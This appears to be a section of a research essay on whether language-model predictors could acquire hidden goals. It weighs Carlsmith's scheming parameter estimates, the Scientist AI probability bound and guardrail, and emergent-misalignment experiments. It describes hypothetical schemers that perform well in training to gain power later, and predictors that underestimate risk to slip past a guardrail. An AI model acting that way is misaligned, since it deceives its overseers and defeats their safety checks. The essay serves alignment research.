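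Experiments on simpler features show how a network can learn features that do not help it predict the next token. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) explain that such a feature can arise because it helps predict a later token, or because the network uses the same weights at every position and the feature is useful at another one. When the researchers blocked training signals from later tokens and used separate weights for early and late positions in small transformers, the networks represented these features much less clearly.

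These features did help with some predictions, and the study identified no training signal for a function that helps with none. But shared weights can make a function run where it has no use. For example, a planner that a network learned for predicting people who plan could also run on other text. Goal machinery could build on that planner, but it would still need a goal of its own and a way to act on that goal.

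The case that a function that doesn't help prediction would persist is stronger, because networks retain unused knowledge for billions of tokens. Whether the function would last until the end of training depends partly on when it formed. Bordt and colleagues estimate from published training settings that the direct contribution of early updates had almost vanished by the end of training. This applied to updates from the first 40% of training for OLMo-7B and the first 10% for Llama 3 405B, assuming a weight decay of 0.1 for the Llama model. A function that formed that early and never helped prediction would probably be gone.

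A function that does not help prediction would be much more likely to survive if it formed late in training. *The AdEMAMix Optimizer* (2024) reports that models remember later batches of text better, and that the learning-rate schedule affects how fast they forget. In a run of a million steps with a weight decay of 0.1 and a learning rate that falls steadily from 0.0003 to zero, a weight that loses its gradient halfway through keeps about 2% of its size, while one that loses it with 100,000 steps left keeps 86%. Low learning rates also make new functions harder to form, so one that formed this late would probably have to consist mostly of parts the model already used for prediction.

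## Applying the estimates to hidden goals in a predictor

A hidden goal could add almost nothing to a predictor's loss and still be very unlikely to arise. Joe Carlsmith's report on scheming estimates how many parameters a goal would take up, which is relevant to how much the goal would add to the loss. In their argument for Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues instead try to limit the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor.

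### Carlsmith's parameter count

Carlsmith asks whether training would favour "schemers", systems that behave well in training so that they can gain power later. Almost any long-term goal could motivate a schemer, so training could produce one with a very simple goal. A system that shares its developers' aims needs a more specific goal, such as being honest, which might take more parameters. To find the largest possible difference, he uses the earlier limit of about a million parameters for storing a concept like honesty. If the simplest goal for a schemer took one parameter, the schemer would need at most 999,999 fewer parameters, about a millionth of a trillion-parameter network.

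But a schemer also needs the concept of honesty, because it has to understand what its training rewards. The saving is therefore only the difference between pointing to one existing concept and pointing to another. He estimates this at no more than about 50 parameters, one for each bit of the label that picks out a concept.

One parameter per bit is generous, since language models have stored two or more bits per parameter. It is less certain how many parameters it takes to turn a label into a motive. Carlsmith thinks training could reuse most of the parameters that already represent a concept, but he calls this uncertain. By the scaling-law estimate, 50 parameters in a trillion lower the loss by about 6 × 10⁻¹³ nats per token, or 6 nats over 10 trillion tokens.

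Carlsmith's main reason for thinking that economy matters is that a simpler goal frees parameters for other uses, which should improve performance. This argument applies the displacement hypothesis to goals, and it holds only if the network has too few parameters for those other uses. He also mentions evidence that randomly initialised networks tend to compute simple functions, which could favour simple goals even if the freed parameters did not improve performance.

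He doubts that training responds to such small savings. He writes that in a process with enough slack, they could easily be "in the noise" compared with choices such as when to stop training. The scaling-law figures support him. Changing the random seed can shift a small model's loss by a thousandth of a nat, which is nearly 90,000 times the effect of saving a million parameters. If he is right, training would not reliably pick the simplest goal, and it would not remove a hidden goal just because doing so saved parameters.

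The estimate covers only the goal, not any parameters that a schemer's extra reasoning might need. A schemer has to work out that good performance now will serve its goal later, and to recognise a safe opportunity to act. Carlsmith suggests that the network might store the conclusion "do well in training" instead of deriving it each time, but the stored conclusion would take up parameters too. Training could then keep the conclusion and discard the goal behind it, leaving a system that simply does well in training. He also guesses that the extra reasoning would use about 0.1% of a model's sequential computation, and he expects this to outweigh a saving of 0.0001% of its parameters.

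### What a predictor of people already has

A network that predicts human writing has many of the abilities needed to pursue a goal, but it uses them to predict people's choices.

| Part | What a good predictor probably has | What would be new |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Concepts of most things people want | A pointer that gives one of them a lasting role |
| Planning | Partial models of how people plan | Planning for the network's own outputs |
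| Knowledge of its situation | Facts about how developers train and test AI | The conclusion that accurate prediction serves the goal |
| Detector | Features for dates, software, tests and so on | A combination of them with very few false alarms |
| Influence on the output | Directions that change tone, character and content | A connection that overrides prediction at the right time |

The case for reuse starts from the argument in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) that language models sometimes infer the beliefs, desires and intentions of the people behind a text, and that these inferences affect the next prediction. Based on the models of the time, the paper describes the inferences as approximate and partial. Current models are much more capable, so they probably model people better.

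A pointer to a goal is useful only if something can act on it. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, an essay that replies to Carlsmith, argues that training is unlikely to favour an engine that could pursue any goal it was given, because the engine would have to retain information irrelevant to its current task and networks usually do better when they specialise. This objection is weaker for a text predictor, because its task includes predicting people with a huge variety of goals, and a flexible model of planning is useful for that.

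The same essay argues that a concept learned for one purpose would probably not work as a target for planning. It gives the example of a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, the system would find ones that exploit the classifier's mistakes, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating. Likewise, a pointer to a concept that is good enough for prediction might produce strange behaviour instead of competent pursuit of the goal. Making the concept robust could take far more than 50 parameters.

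There is better evidence that a model already has ways to influence its output. In emergent misalignment, training on narrow bad advice makes a model behave badly in general, and much of the change seems to strengthen what the model already had. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that fine-tuning shifted only 7 to 27% of the features examined, and that a small fraction of them accounted for most of the change. Features that respond to manipulation strategies and to role play became stronger in every model. Drake and Eberstadt found that a model can contain a misalignment direction before fine-tuning without coherently acting on it, so training may have to connect that direction to behaviour.

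In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for this structure in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model the same answers twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. The difference in activations gave four directions for each of four subjects. On a scale where 1 means the directions span the same space, those for different subjects overlapped by 0.513 on average, compared with 0.0008 for random directions. Adding the shared directions to the original model's activations raised the share of misaligned answers to as much as 45.4%.

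Reusing these directions would cause some interference, because their overlap with a similar set of directions for writing style was 0.182, over 100 times that of random directions. A circuit that used them on ordinary text would therefore also disturb predictions about style. While inactive, the circuit would cause no such disturbance apart from the noise that its weights pass on, so most of the interference again depends on the detector.

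The detector and the planner are the parts most likely to need many new weights, because the detector must avoid false alarms and planning is difficult without writing out the steps. Nobody has measured how many parameters either would need.

### The Scientist AI bound

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues define the ideal answers of their proposed predictor, Scientist AI, as the Bayesian posterior probabilities that follow from a fixed prior and a fixed dataset. The training loss measures how far the predictor's answers are from these ideal ones.

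The system also has a guardrail, which uses the same predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the odds of a specified harm, compared with saying nothing. If the increase is too large, the guardrail withholds the answer. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it with this guardrail would still raise the odds of the harm beyond a set limit, according to the ideal posterior. A dangerous predictor has to underestimate risks, because otherwise the guardrail would withhold its harmful answers.

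The argument assumes that serious harm takes coordination. It excludes disasters that could follow from one mistaken answer and covers harms that need many underestimates of risk, or very large ones, that fit together. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues less formally that a persistent goal requires many coordinated choices, which a randomly initialised network is unlikely to make by chance. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025), a talk on the same programme, describes agentic predictors as an exponentially small part of the space of predictors.

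The rarity of dangerous networks among random ones would not help if training selected for them. Bengio and colleagues therefore require that training never penalise a predictor for causing one outcome instead of another, though the loss may penalise it for wrongly forecasting what its answers would cause. This rules out reinforcement learning on the effects of deployed answers and choosing between saved versions of the predictor by how well things went after release.

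The resulting bound is

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Bengio and colleagues define the two factors by dividing all predictors into narrow bands of similar loss. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the weights are randomized as they are at the start of training. C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share within a band. If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in every band, and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million.

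The proof is short. After training, the dangerous share of each band is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the average over all bands is within the same bound. The hard part is showing that both factors are small, and Bengio and colleagues say neither can be computed directly in practice.

This argument compares predictors within the same accuracy band, so it does not require hidden goals to increase the loss. Even if goal machinery did not reduce accuracy at all, it could still be rare among predictors in that band. Spare capacity can therefore refute the displacement argument without refuting this one.

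Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. The harm requires the guardrail to miss 100 dangerous turns of conversation for each of 100 users, or 10,000 errors. If 1% of the predictors in a band made each error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that the theorem does not assume independence and that the 1% is only illustrative. The real R_shell depends on how strongly the errors are correlated.

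### The sparsity exponent

An appendix to the same paper breaks the bound into parts. Within one loss band,

dangerous share after training ≤ e^(K + K_μ + ln N − dΨ)

d is the number of dimensions in which predictors in the band can differ, roughly the number of queries they can answer. Ψ measures how quickly harmful coordination becomes rare as d grows, and the product dΨ is the sparsity exponent. The other terms offset this exponent. N counts the different patterns of error that would lead to the harm. K_μ measures how much random initial weights favour those patterns over a neutral distribution, and K measures how much training does. Bengio and colleagues expect K and ln N to grow with the number of errors that the harm requires, not with d, which is far larger.

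They calculate the exponent for an idealised case. Each predictor has a list of d errors, one for each answer, and all predictors in a band have about the same total squared error. The case is isotropic, meaning that every way of spreading the error over the answers is equally likely. If m of the dimensions are relevant to the harm, they contain a share u = m/d of the squared error on average. A predictor is dangerous only if they contain at least some larger share v. The fraction of predictors that reach this threshold is at most

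e^(−(d/2) × D), where D = v ln(v/u) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v)/(1 − u))

Take 1,000,000 dimensions, 100 of them relevant to the harm, and a threshold of 0.01. The typical share is u = 100/1,000,000 = 0.0001, so a dangerous predictor must put 100 times the usual share of its error into those dimensions. Then

D = 0.01 × ln 100 + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.9999) ≈ 0.0461 − 0.0099 = 0.0362

Multiplying by d/2 = 500,000 gives 18,100, so at most a fraction e^(−18,100) of the predictors are dangerous, or about one in 10^7,861. Adding a few hundred to the exponent for K, K_μ and ln N would hardly change the result.

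The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that error spreads evenly. Bengio and colleagues warn that the exponent can collapse if harmful deviations align with flat, high-volume directions, meaning directions in which predictors can vary widely without leaving the band. Suppose that predictors vary in only some of the million dimensions, and that the 100 harmful ones are always among them. Applying the same formula to the remaining dimensions gives these limits:

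| Dimensions in which predictors vary | Typical harmful share of the error | Limit on the dangerous fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | e^(−18,100) |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | e^(−703) |
| 20,000 | 0.005 | e^(−19) |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 |

In the last row the typical share has risen to the threshold, so the limit is 1, which is uninformative because a fraction can never exceed 1. The bound can become uninformative even earlier, since with 20,000 dimensions a total of 20 from the other three terms would already cancel the exponent.

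Bengio and colleagues reply that the loss could instead penalise harmful deviations strongly. Predictors would then vary less in those dimensions than in others, and dangerous predictors would be even rarer than the isotropic case implies. Which case holds depends on whether harmful deviations affect the loss.

### Free weights and free answers

Large networks have many flat directions in their weights, but the dimensions in this bound are answers to queries. In the earlier example of two weights that matter only through their sum, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount changes no answer, so the predictor stays at the same point in the space the bound describes. A network can therefore have thousands of free weights even when all its answers are fixed.

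The weights still matter, because they determine how common each predictor is among random networks. Scherlis and Belrose (2025) measured this in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*. Starting from a trained network, they moved the weights in random directions until its predictions had changed by an average of 0.01 nats, and used the distances to estimate the volume of weight settings that behave almost the same. They then weighted this volume by the distribution of initial weights.

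For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimate was about one in 10^360,000,000. e^(−18,100) is large by comparison. Training routinely finds much rarer networks because the loss guides it to them. A tiny R_shell is therefore reassuring only if nothing in training leads towards the dangerous predictors, so much of the argument depends on C_bad.

Scherlis and Belrose also have evidence that supports the bound. They compared an ordinary image classifier with a "poisoned" one that was also trained to do badly on a separate set of images. Both did well on the ordinary training images, but the poisoned network had a smaller volume. This fits the idea that, among networks with similar loss, ordinary training tends to find the kinds that occupy more of weight space. If that held exactly, training would not make dangerous predictors any more common within a band, and C_bad would be 1. Scherlis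 and Belrose think the exact version is probably false for real networks, and they don't know how accurate their volume estimates are.

In the same work, some weights in a classifier of handwritten digits were completely free. Changing them altered no prediction on the test images, because they multiplied pixels that were blank in every one of those images. But changing them would alter the prediction for an image with a mark on one of those pixels. So when the training data leaves a weight free, it can also leave the answer on some other input undetermined, and a hidden goal would act on inputs of that kind.

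To close this gap, Bengio and colleagues require that training give a minimum weight to the guardrail's questions. Harmful errors then raise the loss, though the increase may be very small. Suppose that these questions get 1% of the training weight, that a dangerous pattern affects one in a million of them, and that each affected answer adds 5 nats. The average loss rises by 0.01 × 0.000001 × 5 = 0.00000005 nats. Such a pattern could be devastating in use while barely changing the training loss.

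### One cause for many wrong answers

The chatbot example looks very different if the errors have a common cause. Suppose one in a million predictors in the band answers questions about risk as a character who hides risks would, and that this produces all 10,000 errors. The dangerous share is then at least one in a million, no matter how many users or turns the harmful plan involves.

Such a cause seems possible because a good predictor already has models of people who deceive consistently. It would only need to use one of those models in the wrong place, rather than learn each lie separately. R_shell describes random networks, almost none of which can predict anything, but in a band of low loss it counts only the few that predict well. Those would presumably model people too. Reusing these models could therefore raise R_shell itself, as well as giving training more opportunities to produce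 a dangerous predictor.

Description length gives a rough idea of how much difference this could make. Scherlis and Belrose interpret the negative logarithm of a network's volume as the information needed to specify it, so a volume of e^(−18,100) corresponds to about 26,100 bits, or 3.3 kilobytes. If a change that takes fewer bits than this to specify could make a good predictor dangerous, dangerous predictors would be more common than the isotropic case allows. In one experiment, training just 13 numbers, or 208 bits, improved a model's answers to maths problems in general. Rank-one updates have also shifted behaviour across unrelated subjects. Neither experiment produced a working hidden goal, which might take far more bits to specify.

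*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* gives an example of coordination without direct training. A network trained on 992 of the 100 million possible four-digit addition problems learned to solve others. Nearly all the functions that fit the 992 examples fail on the rest, so someone counting functions would have predicted failure, but the network learned a shared method that produced many correct answers at once. The essay uses this against the claim that schemers are likely because there are many possible schemers. The example is equally a reason not to conclude that a coordinated pattern is unlikely because there are many uncoordinated ones. The analogy is incomplete, since the 992 examples did favour addition, while nothing in Scientist AI's training is supposed to favour harm.

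A trained model also has far fewer independent answers than possible queries. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, made large tables of a model's scores, with a row for each prompt and columns for possible continuations. If the table has low rank, every row is a mixture of a few shared patterns. In OLMo-7B, the size of the i-th most important pattern fell roughly as 1/i^0.536. With any exponent above 0.5, a fixed number of patterns describes the table to a given accuracy, however large the table gets. In OLMo-1B before training, the exponent was 0.374, so the number of patterns needed would keep growing with the table.

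They even generated continuations of a prompt by combining the model's scores for nonsense prompts. They needed the model's scores for the real prompt to choose the right combination, but not to generate the text. The results were usually coherent but only approximated the model's real predictions. This suggests that the effective number of dimensions is far below the number of queries. But the tables describe one network's answers, while the bound concerns differences between networks. A few rare, harmful answers could also fit within the approximation error.

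Fine-tuning experiments come closer to comparing different networks at equal loss. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on narrow harmful data with different learning schedules. They looked for runs that fitted the data equally well but stayed better aligned on other questions, and found no strong examples. The training changed the model's activations in similar ways on the training prompts and on unrelated ones. In these experiments, learning to give one kind of bad answer seems to have led the models to give many other kinds.

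Nadaf's measurements support reuse but count against flatness. Removing the shared persona directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, although it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour. But none of the corresponding directions in the weights was flat, and the loss curved upwards about seven times as steeply along them as along random directions. The harmful change was coordinated and showed up clearly in the loss, as Bengio and colleagues would hope. The result comes from one model, and a persona that appeared only after a rare trigger might leave the loss much flatter.

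Researchers dispute how to interpret all these experiments. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) says the reason for such broad effects is still contested, and cites evidence that the measured rates depend on who judges the answers. Rao and colleagues found only limited evidence of stable internal signs of emergent misalignment. The experiments also trained models on harmful examples, whereas an accidental goal in a predictor would have to form without them.

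Bengio and colleagues have a more specific reply to the worry about reuse. Their design rewrites the training data so that most text appears as a claim by a particular source, and the predictor has to estimate separately whether the claim is true. A model of a deceiver then helps to explain what the deceiver wrote, but does not determine the predictor's answers to factual questions. If the predictor assigned a high probability to a malicious agent having produced its data, it should forecast harm from that agent and make the guardrail stricter. They also want the predictor to output its reasons as explicit statements, each with a probability, so that a hidden motive would either appear in the reasons or make them inconsistent.

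These measures could make the mistake less likely, but the paper specifies what the rewriting must achieve and does not yet give a finished method. Ordinary language models lack this protection because they learn to continue a deceiver's text in the deceiver's voice. Even in Scientist AI, a process in the weights could still give plausible reasons while underestimating risk on a few important questions. Bengio and colleagues answer that such errors would add to the loss, would be rare within each band, and would not be encouraged by training. The last two claims are again that R_shell and C_bad are small.

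They propose ways to test both. Researchers could take predictors with nearly equal loss and check whether anything the optimiser responds to, such as gradients or curvature, predicts which ones have a harmless stand-in for the dangerous pattern. If something does, C_bad could be large. They could also search for dangerous predictors within narrow loss bands. Finding many would rule out a small R_shell, but finding none would not confirm it, because a search can easily miss something that occurs once in 10^15 networks.
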